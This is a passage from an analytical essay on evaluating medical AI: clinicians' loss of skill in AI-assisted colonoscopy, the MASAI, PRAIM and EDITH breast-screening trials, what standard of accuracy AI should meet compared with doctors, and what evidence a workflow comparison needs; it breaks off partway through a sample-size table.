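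The table compares this example with two versions of the Polish result. One uses the rates Budzyń and colleagues observed. The other keeps the unaided rate of 22.4% but assumes the AI adds the 8.1 points found in the randomised trials.

| Share of procedures with AI on | Example (28% before) | Polish rates (28.4% before) | Polish unaided rate, trial gain (28.4% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25.0% | 23.1% | 24.4% |
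| 50% | 28.0% | 23.9% | 26.5% |
| 75% | 31.0% | 24.6% | 28.5% |
| 100% | 34.0% | 25.3% | 30.5% |

At the detection rates observed in Poland, AI never breaks even. With the 8.1-point gain from the randomised trials, it breaks even when used in about 74% of procedures. If the doctors in those trials had not already lost skill, the gain should be added to the original 28.4% instead, and the break-even share falls to about 43%. If AI causes no loss of skill, as in the Norwegian and Japanese studies, any use that improves detection is worthwhile.

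Actual use can be close to these thresholds. Orzeszko and colleagues cite a study in which doctors who could choose whether to use the AI turned it on in 52.1% of procedures. In the example, that rate of use would raise detection from 28% to only about 28.3%. The calculation assumes that doctors lose the same six percentage points however often they use the tool, but someone who used it once a week would probably lose less.

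Brief outages barely change the average detection rate, which is still 33.9% if the AI is on in 99% of procedures. But for patients whom the tool excludes, detection falls from 28% to 22%, and they don't benefit from the AI however much the average improves. The same is true of patients whom the same doctors treat at a second clinic without AI.

### Keeping skills in practice

Diaz (2026) reports in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* that hospitals are adding safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgment. Banner Health, a US hospital group, reviews every AI tool before it reaches trainees, according to Dyrda (2026) in *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine*. Such reviews can keep out bad tools, but doctors who use good tools still need to practice without them.

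van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods with the AI off, either in routine work or in simulation. Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend the same for trainees. Nobody has tested whether such sessions preserve skill. The Japanese and Polish studies are the nearest thing to a test, since in both the doctors regularly worked without AI. Unaided detection held up in Japan and fell in Poland, so regular unaided work may not be enough by itself.

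In the example, switching the AI off for 100 of every 1,000 procedures so that doctors can practise on real patients means finding adenomas in six fewer patients, even if the doctors keep their full skill. That is hard to justify if they will almost never work unaided. Doctors can avoid these missed findings by practising on simulators, and radiologists can practise on old scans with known answers, which also lets them see what they missed.

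Doctors who judge each case before seeing the AI's answer get practice on every patient. The German mammography software shows its warnings only after the radiologist has judged the case, but it shows its normal tags beforehand. Judging first is hardly possible in colonoscopy, because the AI's boxes appear on the live video. Studies of judging first have measured doctors' accuracy at the time rather than their skill months later. The best support for this approach comes from outside medicine. Trattner describes an experiment in which high-school students who had practised mathematics with unrestricted AI later did worse than students who had practised without it. A version of the AI that gave structured guidance largely avoided this harm.

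van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to audit results with and without AI separately. This would reveal a loss that the combined figure hides, but it can't reliably identify individual doctors who are slipping. Detecting a fall from 28% to 22% would take about 800 unaided colonoscopies before the AI and 800 after. A hospital could reach that number only by pooling its endoscopists, and it would have to start counting before it switched the AI on.

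## Breast screening: testing the whole reading process

Overlapping errors and careless checking are hard to measure separately, but researchers can measure their combined effect by randomly assigning patients to two complete workflows. The best example is the Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), which compared breast screening with and without AI. According to AuntMinnieEurope, it was the first randomised trial of AI in mammography screening to report final results, which appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

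### How MASAI worked

Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram, usually every 18 months to two years. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a Swedish trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two workflows (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*). In the control group, two radiologists read every scan without AI. In the other group, a commercial program called Transpara first scored every scan from 1 to 10, with higher scores for more suspicious scans. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read scans that scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

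A radiologist still read every scan, so the AI could not clear anyone on its own. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the radiologists' reading work fell by 44%. The saving came from dropping most second readings. Double reading takes 200 readings per 100 scans, so a 44% cut leaves 112, which means two radiologists read about 12 scans in every 100.

Sorting scans like this is possible because a good program gives its highest scores to most of the cancers. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, a Norwegian study of stored scans, reported that the 3% of scans with the highest scores included more than 80% of the cancers found at screening.

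If the radiologists in MASAI looked less carefully at scans with low scores, or if the AI and the single radiologist missed the same cancers, those misses would count against the AI workflow in the trial's results. But the trial can't separate the effects of the AI's sorting, its marks and the lack of a second reader.

### Why the trial counted interval cancers

Tests on stored scans often compare the AI's answers with the cancers that radiologists found. Like tests of sepsis models against billing codes, they don't penalise an AI for missing what the clinicians also missed. Counting interval cancers avoids this problem because they are found after screening, for example when a woman notices a lump. Subelack and colleagues note that these cancers also tend to be more aggressive and more often fatal than cancers found at screening.

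An update can make a program match radiologists' findings more often without making it better at detecting the cancers they missed, so its measured benefit can depend on which cancers are counted. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compares version 1.7 of Transpara, which MASAI used, with version 2.1 on Norwegian scans. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%, but to 44.5% of interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings), compared with 45.0% for the older version.

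A top score from the AI doesn't mean that a radiologist would have found the cancer. Before the MASAI trial reported, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, had an AI score the earlier mammograms of 429 Swedish women who later had interval cancers, but no radiologist had to act on the scores. In MASAI, about 12% of scans got the top score of 10, but radiologists recalled only 2.2% of the women in the AI group for more tests, according to an early analysis in *Augmentation or erosion?*. So they must have dismissed at least four-fifths of the scans with the top score.

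Interval cancers have drawbacks as an outcome. Some leave no sign on the earlier scan, so no reader could have caught them. They are also rare, so a trial has to be very large, and researchers must wait until the next screening to count them. Programmes with longer gaps between screenings will have more of them, so Swedish and British rates are not comparable.

### What "non-inferior" means

The table combines figures from Gommers and colleagues with the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

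| | AI workflow | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The average error was almost the same in both groups (roughly 1.6% and 1.7%) because false alarms outnumbered missed cancers by about nine to one. Someone who looked only at the average would conclude that the AI workflow only saved time.

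The trial mainly tested whether the AI workflow led to more interval cancers. The preset non-inferiority margin allowed a rate up to 20% higher than the control group's. The observed ratio was 0.88, with an uncertainty range from 0.65 to 1.18. The top of that range was below 1.20, so the AI workflow narrowly passed.

The trial found 12% fewer interval cancers with the AI workflow, as Lund University reports, but this doesn't establish that the workflow prevents them. If the two workflows were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about 41% of trials. The results are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. A trial would need almost 1.2 million women to have a good chance of confirming a 12% fall at these rates.

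The researchers were prepared to accept at most a 20% rise in interval cancers, or about 35 more for every 100,000 women. The trial's results make a rise that large unlikely.

The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 compared with 89), large (38 compared with 48) or of an aggressive subtype (43 compared with 59). These differences are encouraging, but they aren't three separate confirmations, because one tumour can be invasive, large and aggressive. Gommers and colleagues report them only descriptively.

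### The extra cancers found at screening

The clearest difference was in the number of cancers found at screening. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 expert panel position paper, reports 5.0 per 1,000 women without AI and 6.4 with it, an increase of 29%. False alarms did not rise significantly.

This explains most of the improvement in sensitivity, which the trial calculated as

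cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

The published figures imply that the radiologists found about 340 cancers in the AI group and 260 in the control group. With as many interval cancers as the control group (93), the AI group would still have had a sensitivity of about 78.5%. So roughly 70% of the gain in sensitivity comes from finding more cancers at screening, and the rest from having fewer interval cancers.

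Adding the interval cancers gives about 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Random assignment should have produced groups with similar numbers of cancers, and chance would rarely cause a gap this wide. So some women in the control group probably had cancers that nobody had found by the end of the two years.

Finding those cancers early helps a woman if they would have grown. If they would never have caused symptoms, finding them is overdiagnosis, and it harms her by leading to treatment she didn't need. The extra cancers in MASAI were mostly small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes, which the European panel takes as a sign of real benefit. But small invasive tumours can also be slow-growing. Results from a second screening round would be more informative, but MASAI covered only one. If the AI workflow had found cancers early, fewer should turn up in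 that group in the next round, whereas overdiagnosis would not reduce the later number.

### What MASAI leaves open

The trial tested one version of one product in one region of Sweden. A hospital that buys another product, or updates this one, would have to show separately that the result still holds. The control group seems to have been a fair baseline. Its sensitivity of 73.8% was slightly higher than the 69.9% to 71.7% that *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports for the German programme between 2011 and 2016, although the two countries screen different age groups.

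Sensitivity improved consistently across age groups and levels of breast density, but the trial has no results by race or ethnicity. Even if the researchers had recorded ethnicity, there would have been too few interval cancers to check a minimum standard for each group. A group that made up 5% of the women would have had about nine of the 175 interval cancers.

MASAI also didn't test how well radiologists read without AI after months of using it. If the same radiologists read the scans of both groups, a loss of skill could have made the AI workflow look better by comparison, as may have happened in colonoscopy trials.

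The trial also did not measure deaths. Screening prevents about 1,300 deaths a year in the United Kingdom among 2.1 million women screened. At that rate, it would prevent about 33 deaths among as many women as were in each MASAI group. A better reading workflow could change that number by only a few, which is far too small a difference for the trial to detect.

### Germany's PRAIM study

PRAIM, the German study in which radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds reading scans tagged as normal, was more than four times as large as MASAI. It covered 12 sites, 119 radiologists and mammography machines from five manufacturers, so its results are less likely to depend on local conditions. But two radiologists read every scan in both groups, and in the AI group one or both of them used the software. PRAIM therefore shows how AI might improve double reading, but it did not test whether AI can replace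 a second reader.

Its other weakness is that radiologists chose, scan by scan, whether to use the AI. Some used it to read the scans it had tagged as normal, then switched to their old software for the rest, partly because that software could enlarge all four views of the breasts at once. That left more of the suspicious scans in the control group. Eisemann and colleagues learned of this during the study and replaced their planned analysis with one that adjusted for which radiologists read each scan and whether the AI had tagged it as normal.

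| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, as recorded | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, as recorded | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment raised the gain in cancers found from about 7% to 17.6% and changed a 16% rise in recalls to a 2.5% fall that could be due to chance. Eisemann and colleagues found in simulations that the method corrected the bias, and several alternative analyses gave similar results. Still, the conclusion depends on their having identified everything important that influenced the radiologists' choices, which would be unnecessary with random assignment.

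PRAIM's extra detections also raise more concern about overdiagnosis than MASAI's. Of the one additional cancer per 1,000 women, about 0.6 was ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance. In MASAI, sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones. The software, the workflow or chance might explain the difference, and data on PRAIM's interval cancers should help to show how useful its extra detections were. Vara, which makes the software, employs some of PRAIM's authors.

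Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the 57% of scans that the software tagged as normal. The AI group would still have found 16.7% more cancers than the control group, and recalls would have been 15% lower. They counted the 20 cancers that radiologists found among those scans as missed, and assumed that radiologists would read the remaining scans in the same way without the easy ones.

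### Studies that compare workflows on paper

Another design compares several workflows on the same women. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, two radiologists and an AI each read every scan, and the radiologists did not see the AI's results. According to Eisemann and colleagues, the AI and one radiologist together found 4% more cancers than the two radiologists (uncertainty range 0% to 9%) and recalled 4% fewer women.

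Every workflow in ScreenTrustCAD covered the same women, so chance differences between groups could not distort the comparison. But the radiologists couldn't see the AI's answer, so the study can't show whether seeing it would make them complacent. It also can't show how many interval cancers the AI and one radiologist would have left on their own. If the second radiologist caught a cancer that the AI and the first radiologist missed, the woman got treatment, so the cancer never became an interval cancer.

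A Norwegian study by Moshina and colleagues proposes a much larger cut in radiologists' reading. The study, described by Yao and Chae (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, ran a commercial AI over 30,724 stored tomosynthesis (three-dimensional mammography) examinations. The AUC was 0.93 for cancers found at screening and interval cancers combined, and giving the AI a woman's earlier scans did not significantly change it. Under the proposed rule, the AI would read every scan first, and radiologists would read only those it rated high-risk. This would cut their reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers found at screening.

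A 70% cut differs from MASAI's in kind as well as size. If at least one radiologist read every scan, the work could fall by at most half. Saving 70% would leave at least 40% of the scans unread by any radiologist, so the AI would decide those cases alone. MASAI therefore provides no direct evidence that the rule is safe.

At the Swedish control group's rate of 5 cancers found per 1,000 women, missing 2.7% of cancers would mean about 14 missed per 100,000 women. If all of them became interval cancers, the Swedish interval cancer rate would rise by about 8%, well within MASAI's margin. The rule might also prevent some interval cancers by drawing attention to scans that radiologists had passed, but stored scans can't show whether radiologists would act on those alerts.

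A French study by Tourasse and colleagues, which Yao and Chae discuss alongside the Norwegian one, tested AI in the opposite role, as a safety net for mammograms already classified as normal or benign. In that role, AI can find missed cancers but can't correct a radiologist's false alarms. Its value depends on how many more healthy women are recalled for each extra cancer found, and on whether the radiologists who review its alerts can distinguish cancers from false alarms.

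Researchers can easily compare many such arrangements. SelectScience's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* describes a test of 17, in which the best used AI both to replace one reader and to provide an extra check. The best arrangement in such a test will usually look somewhat better than it is, because luck helps decide which one wins, so it needs its own trial.

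### The British trial

EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) will compare two AI workflows with double reading in about 660,000 women at around 30 UK centres. Recruitment began in Cambridge in November 2026, according to The New Statesman's *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026). Four AI companies are taking part.

The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), sets out the design. In one workflow, a radiologist or other trained expert reads the scan first and the AI acts as the second reader. In the other, as in MASAI, the AI sorts scans by likelihood of cancer, so that one expert reads those with a low likelihood and two read those with a high likelihood. Scans with a very high likelihood always go to arbitration, in which one or more further experts make the final decision.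 Each centre runs all three workflows on different, randomly assigned clinic days and uses one randomly assigned AI program.

This design fills several of MASAI's gaps. It can separate the effect of replacing the second reader from the effect of sorting. ESMO Daily Reporter's *Will AI reshape breast cancer screening?* quotes the oncologist Delaloge as saying that AI's value as a second reader "has not been formally demonstrated yet". EDITH will also report results by ethnicity and income, and record how experts' reading changes with experience and time on task. If the AI can't read a woman's scans, for example because she has breast implants, two humans will read them, but she will still be counted in her assigned group. The results will therefore reflect how the workflow performs for everybody.

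The trial's first results will cover cancers found and women recalled. The researchers consider one extra cancer per 1,000 women a meaningful gain and will tolerate up to two extra recalls per 1,000. Across the 2.1 million women screened in the United Kingdom each year, that would mean 2,100 more cancers found and at most 4,200 more recalls. Sian Taylor-Phillips, who co-leads the trial, told the BBC that researchers also want to avoid overdiagnosis. The first results can't show whether they have, because finding harmless cancers would also raise the detection rate.

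The researchers will report interval cancers only in the final analysis. Recruitment is due to end in November 2028, and they plan more than three years of follow-up, so the results can't arrive before late 2031. With about 220,000 women in each workflow, EDITH may be too small to confirm a 12% fall in interval cancers, although the three years between British screenings leave more time for these cancers to appear.

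### Where national programmes stand

Many Swedish regions have already started using AI in screening, according to Lund University, and so have other parts of Europe. Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, says that a region mainly has to connect the software to its computer systems. In Germany, Eisemann and colleagues want screening guidelines to include AI. Ireland's health service is "exploring" AI because of rising demand and a shortage of radiographers, according to The Irish Times' *AI being examined for use in State’s breast cancer screening* (2026). But software that reads scans mainly saves time for radiologists, rather than for the radiographers who take the images.

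The United Kingdom is waiting for the results of the EDITH trial. The NHS will change its practice only if the evidence shows that reading with AI is as safe and effective as the present method, according to 张 (2026), in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, a Xinhua news report on Cambridge's announcement. The Royal College of Radiologists, in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, welcomes the trial but warns that it won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

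If the Swedish result carried over to the United Kingdom, waiting to adopt the workflow would mean missing an extra 1.4 cancers per 1,000 women, or about 2,900 a year, though some of those might be overdiagnosed. Sweden's regions have good evidence for adopting the workflow that MASAI tested. That evidence would not support letting the AI clear scans alone, as the Norwegian rule would, because in MASAI a radiologist read every scan.

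## Whether AI should meet a higher standard than doctors

Sweden's regions and the United Kingdom have responded differently to the same evidence on AI in breast screening. People who want a higher standard for AI than for doctors may want it to make fewer errors, or may want its makers to provide stronger evidence of its error rate. These demands have different drawbacks, and the arguments for one don't always support the other.

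### What Swedish doctors and the public would accept

*Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* (Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues, 2026) reports a questionnaire mailed in 2025 to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 members of the public in Sweden. It covered three tasks: sorting patients with chest pain, sorting patients with sore throats, and spotting heart attacks on an ECG. For each task, it gave the accuracy of human staff and asked respondents to write down how many missed cases and needless referrals they would accept from an AI. The table shows the answers for chest pain.

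| | Nurse | AI, physicians' minimum | AI, public's minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies referred, out of 100 | 84 | 95 | 100 |
| Other patients referred needlessly, out of 100 | 66 | 50 | 50 |

The answers for the other two tasks followed a similar pattern. Only 45% of the physicians (about 225) and 31% of the members of the public surveyed (about 155) replied. People with strong views on AI may have been more likely to reply, so the exact figures are uncertain.

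Both groups wanted fewer missed emergencies and fewer needless referrals, although reducing one usually increases the other. For example, *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* reports that software set to catch more than 99% of abnormal scans correctly cleared only 28% to 67% of the normal ones.

A strict limit can also protect patients less than a loose one. An AI that caught 92 of 100 emergencies would fail both groups' standards, but a clinic that rejected it for that reason would keep missing 16 emergencies in every 100 instead of 8.

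The questionnaire asked for numbers, so it can't show why people chose them. A smaller survey suggests that some of the gap has little to do with patients. At a Copenhagen hospital, a program for grading knee arthritis misclassified its first patient, and the team began to wonder how many mistakes were acceptable. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) reports that 44 members of the radiology department would accept errors in 11.3% of cases from people but only 6.8% from AI. In earlier tests, the program had erred in 13% of cases and human readers in 10% to 14%. The researchers suggest that staff forgive colleagues more easily because they know and like them. That may explain the gap, but it doesn't justify it, since a patient who gets the wrong treatment is no better off if the staff like the person who misread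 the X-ray.

Patients may care less about whether AI makes the decision than such surveys imply. *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions* asked people with an eye disease to rank whole arrangements for deciding on treatment. The error rate, and whether anyone checked the result, mattered much more to them than whether a person or an AI made the decision. Several commented that AI should not be used at all, but the overall rankings did not support that view. People asked for a limit may give a stricter one than they would insist on if they had to give something up for it.

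### Reasons to ask more of AI

One flaw in shared software can harm patients in many hospitals at once, so an AI should make somewhat fewer errors than doctors in normal years to compensate for the bad ones. But this risk justifies a much smaller margin than the Swedish respondents wanted. Suppose the AI misses 5 of 100 emergencies in a normal year, as the physicians required, and in a bad year a flaw makes it miss all 100. Its long-run average would match the nurse's 16 only if about one year in nine were that bad. Staff would surely notice such a large failure long before the year ended.

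People who still want the margin may think that many deaths in one year are worse than the same number spread over decades, or they may doubt that the AI will miss only 5. That doubt is reasonable, because the software for reading ECGs missed far more heart attacks in prospective studies than in retrospective ones. But it is a reason to test the AI in practice, and if those tests go well, it no longer supports a stricter limit.

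Unclear responsibility is also a weak reason to require AI to make fewer errors than doctors. However rare such errors are, a patient whose emergency the software missed needs to know whether the hospital, the developer or the doctor is responsible. A hospital can settle this by accepting liability before it starts using the software. Berz argues in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that doctors have no duty to adopt or rely on AI unless an institution has endorsed it and they know enough about it to make informed judgements.

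AI can also make mistakes that look senseless to people. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) asked people to rate systems that spot people in images for driverless trains. In one experiment, the average rating was 95 for an error-free system, 66 for one with plausible misses, and 53 for one with implausible misses. The harsher rating makes some sense, because when a system overlooks something obvious, it is hard to predict what it will overlook next.

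In a clinic, however, a colleague is more likely to catch a senseless error than a plausible one. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 of 22 interviewees raised the problem of AI giving wrong answers confidently, which a junior doctor may not feel able to question. Senseless errors are therefore a reason for a higher standard mainly where the AI acts alone, while confident errors are a reason for one mainly where an inexperienced person checks its answers.

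### An equal standard and the cost of delay

The argument from average error is that a mistake harms the patient equally whoever makes it. Robert Wachter concludes in the Computer History Museum's *A Giant Leap* that people should judge AI by whether it improves on present care, with its long waits and preventable errors, rather than by whether it is flawless. Rowe (2026), in *We hold AI health advice to a standard we've never applied*, objects that critics treat possible errors as a reason to avoid AI but not existing care. Rowe puts diagnostic errors in primary care at 10% to 15% and adds that delayed care also kills people.

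Holding AI to the same standard as doctors requires knowing the error rates of both, and nobody has a reliable rate for patients' ordinary use of chatbots. Users also differ in what care they could get without a chatbot. Rowe reports that one in seven people in the UK turn to a chatbot rather than their family doctor, a quarter of them because of waiting times. Many of the others could presumably have seen a doctor in reasonable time.

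Breast screening data allow a rough estimate of the harm from a month's delay in deploying AI. In the Swedish MASAI trial, interval cancers fell from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000 women with the AI workflow. According to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026), the English programme screened 2.15 million women in 2024/25, or about 179,000 a month. If the workflow had the same effect in England, each month of delay would mean about 38 more interval cancers, or about 2,300 over the five years to late 2031, the earliest date for the final results of the British trial, EDITH. This estimate ignores the extra cancers found at screening, since some may be harmless.

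Within the trial's uncertainty range, a month's delay could mean anything from 110 more interval cancers to 57 fewer. Delay would mean fewer interval cancers if the AI workflow leads to more of them than the present one, and judging by that trial alone, the chance of that is roughly one in five. British women also wait longer between screenings than Swedish women, which could make the numbers larger in either direction.

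Delay is therefore more likely to do harm than to prevent it, but it also provides information. If England had adopted the workflow everywhere at once, it would have had no comparison group to show whether the Swedish result holds with other software and longer gaps between screenings. EDITH reduces the harm from waiting because it assigns two-thirds of its 660,000 women to reading with AI. A rollout in random order, like the one in the Saudi sepsis trial, would reduce it further because every site would have the AI by the end.

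Some of the waiting produced no evidence. BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* announced that the EDITH trial would start in April 2025. It received ethical approval that November, when the ISRCTN registry listed May 2026 as the start of enrolment. At 38 interval cancers a month, this 13-month delay in the planned start comes to about 490 cancers. Nobody can identify these women, whereas a hospital can often trace a cancer that an AI missed.

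### Accepting a less accurate AI

*Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standards than Humans* (Mainz, Munch and Bjerring, 2023) argues that it can be right to use an AI that is less accurate than doctors if it is faster or cheaper. The paper compares the AI with the best human who is "reasonably available", which in practice usually means whoever the AI would replace, rather than a top specialist who can't see every patient.

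Their argument from speed applies when delay is very dangerous and unnecessary treatment is tolerable. In their example, doctors and an AI each assess 100 patients for sepsis, but the AI does it earlier.

| | Doctors | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients judged correctly | 90 | 80 |
| Cases of sepsis missed | 5 | 10 |
| False alarms | 5 | 10 |
| Deaths because the diagnosis came too late | 10 | 0 |
| All deaths, if every missed patient dies | 15 | 10 |

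In the example, the AI makes twice as many errors, yet five fewer patients die. The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on the alarms coming early and on staff acting on them. The first version of Epic's sepsis alert gave a median warning of zero minutes at two emergency departments, and with that little warning the AI in the example would have no advantage to offset its extra misses. Mainz and colleagues also describe antibiotics and fluids as very safe for individual patients, which is too generous because extra fluid can be dangerous for someone with heart failure.

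The example also assumes that the AI replaces doctors. If doctors keep looking for sepsis too, they can still find some of the 10 patients the AI missed, and the hospital gets the early warnings without giving up the doctors' accuracy. Speed is therefore a good reason to use a less accurate AI alongside doctors, but a weaker reason to rely on it alone.

The argument from cost is that a cheaper AI frees money for other patients. Suppose it saves a hospital $50,000 on every 10,000 scans but misses two more cancers than radiologists would. Using it makes sense only if the hospital can prevent more harm with the $50,000 than the two missed cancers cause. Mainz and colleagues accept that this depends on where the money goes. As a doubtful case, they give a cheap AI that misses slightly more stomach cancers, with the savings going to better care for broken ankles. Their argument is stronger when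 a hospital accepts slightly worse detection of a mild disease to pay for better treatment of a serious one. If the savings never reach other patients, the argument doesn't apply.

### Clinics where nobody would read the scan

The case for a lower standard is strongest where patients would otherwise have no specialist. The World Health Organization recommends three programs for reading chest X-rays "in place of human readers" in tuberculosis screening, because radiologists are scarce in the countries where the disease is most common, according to *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*. Asking about symptoms is a poor substitute for an X-ray, because 40% to 79% of people with infectious tuberculosis in surveys across Africa and Asia did not report classic symptoms such as a long-lasting cough.

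Even here, the WHO attaches conditions. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* reports that the recommendation excludes children under 15 and rests on evidence of low to moderate certainty. A laboratory test must also confirm the diagnosis, so the software is used to choose who gets the test, not who gets treatment.

Where radiologists exist but are badly overstretched, the human baseline can be very low. *AI-Powered Chest X-Ray for Diagnosing Pulmonary Tuberculosis* covers 93,319 patients at 39 county and township facilities in Yichang, China, of whom 273 had laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis. Radiologists identified 70 of them (25.6%) in their original reports. Software run later on the same scans flagged 229 (83.9%). A program that found only 60% of cases would look poor at a specialist hospital, but here it would have found 164, more than twice as many as the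 radiologists did.

False alarms still matter, because a poor clinic may have few laboratory tests. If the software wrongly flagged 10% of the healthy patients in Yichang, the clinics would have to test about 40 healthy people for every case it found. The low baseline justifies the software only while care without it remains poor. If a clinic could afford a radiologist but uses the software as a reason not to hire one, the patient's alternative to the software is a radiologist rather than an unread scan.

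### What decides between the positions

Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu, in *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?*, propose requiring more evidence and supervision as risk rises. They define risk as the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity and by the uncertainty of both estimates. Low-risk tools can go straight into use with monitoring, while riskier ones need ethical approval, human oversight and clinical studies. They also multiply expected benefit by uncertainty. Taken literally, this would make a poorly proven benefit look larger, and it would make more sense to give uncertain benefits less weight.

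Their scheme helps weigh the stakes and the state of the evidence. Whether AI should meet a higher, equal or lower standard than doctors also depends on what care patients would get without the AI and how soon anyone would notice a failure. Both differ greatly between the uses of AI below.

| Use of AI | Patient's alternative | Harm if the AI is wrong | When a miss would come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
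| Reading tuberculosis X-rays where nobody else does | No reading | A case stays undetected, as it would have anyway | Perhaps never |
| Sepsis alert added to normal care | Doctors' own judgement, which continues | Unneeded treatment, or no early warning | Within hours or days |
| Clearing mammograms without a radiologist | One or two radiologists | A cancer grows untreated | Months or years later |

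A lower standard is acceptable at the tuberculosis clinic because a miss leaves the patient no worse off than before. The sepsis alert is good enough if doctors do better with it than without it. Clearing mammograms should require stricter proof than either, because the software would remove a check that patients now have and its misses would stay hidden for a long time.

It also makes sense to require less proof for a trial that keeps the existing staff than for permanently replacing them, because the trial is easier to reverse. When something goes wrong, a hospital can switch the software off within a day only if it still employs its second readers and its radiologists haven't lost the skill.

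### Disagreements that more data will not settle

Better studies could show exactly how many needless referrals it takes to catch one more emergency, but the Swedish physicians and the public might still disagree about whether catching it was worth those referrals. Data also could not settle whether a hospital does something worse by introducing software that harms a patient than by holding back software that would have saved one. Someone who believes it does can accept every number in the delay calculation and still prefer to wait. Nor can data settle whether many small benefits can outweigh a few grave harms, a question on which Mainz and colleagues deliberately take no side.

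Some people want a person to decide, and a health service can respect that without imposing it on everyone. Women invited to EDITH, for example, can opt out. But a programme has to choose one alarm threshold and one adoption date for all its patients. Allen and colleagues would have the clinicians introducing the tool discuss such trade-offs, with patients helping to rate how bad each outcome is. The Swedish answers suggest that clinicians deciding alone would tolerate more missed emergencies than the public would.

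## What a comparison with human performance should require

People who agree on how strict to be with an AI still have to decide what evidence would show that it meets their standard. Each of the seven requirements below guards against one way a lower average error can mislead a hospital. The same invented tool is the example for all seven.

A hospital group X-rays 50,000 patients a year for suspected fractures, and 10,000 of them have one. An emergency doctor reads each X-ray and treats the patient straight away. The next day a radiologist reads the same X-ray, and the hospital calls the patient back if the doctor missed something. A company offers software to replace the radiologist's check. In a reader study, the software missed 6% of fractures and wrongly flagged 3% of patients without fractures, while radiologists missed 8% and wrongly flagged 4%. The software's average error is therefore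 3.6%, compared with 4.8% for the radiologists.

In the new workflow, the doctor would record a reading and then see the software's. A radiologist would look only at X-rays on which the two still disagreed. For simplicity, this example assumes that radiologists settle every disagreement correctly and that, in either workflow, a fracture goes untreated only if both readers miss it.

### Compare the new workflow with the one it replaces

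The reader study compared the software with a radiologist, but the hospital would be replacing one pair of readers with another. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial that compares the two complete workflows and follows patients until missed fractures are found. Here that takes about six weeks, because patients who are still in pain come back.

The hospital's present workflow misses about 4% of fractures. Before the trial, the hospital sets a non-inferiority margin of 1.5 percentage points, the largest increase in missed fractures it will accept. Showing that the new workflow stays within this margin takes about 2,100 fractures in each arm. The hospital enrols 22,000 patients in a little over five months and finds 2,200 fractures in each arm. Doctors working with radiologists miss 88 of them (4.0%), and doctors working with the software miss 77 (3.5%). Allowing for chance, the new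 workflow could be up to about 0.4 points worse, which is well inside the margin.

Shadow deployment is a cheaper substitute. It would show which fractures both the doctor and the software missed, but not how doctors react to the software's answers. Amoei and colleagues therefore recommend a second round in which clinicians use the software.

### How many patients a comparison needs

One hospital group can run the fracture trial because a fifth of its patients have a fracture. Cancer screening needs far more people. Suppose two screening workflows each find 80% of cancers, and a trial has to show that the new one is at most five percentage points worse. The number of cancers needed in each arm is

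*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

where *p* is the sensitivity (0.80) and *d* the margin (0.05). The 1.645 limits to 5% the chance of passing a workflow that is worse by the full margin. The 0.842 gives an equally good workflow an 80% chance of passing. The answer is about 790 cancers. At six cancers per 1,000 women, that means some 130,000 women in each arm, and the whole trial would be two and a half times as large as MASAI.

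A paired design, in which both workflows judge the same scans, needs fewer women because cancers that both find or both miss cancel out in the comparison. If the correlation (φ) between their misses is 0.5, the workflows disagree on 16% of cancers. The table shows the effect on sample size.

| Largest loss of sensitivity to rule out | Cancers in each arm | Women in a trial with two arms | Women in a paired design |
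|---|---|---|---|
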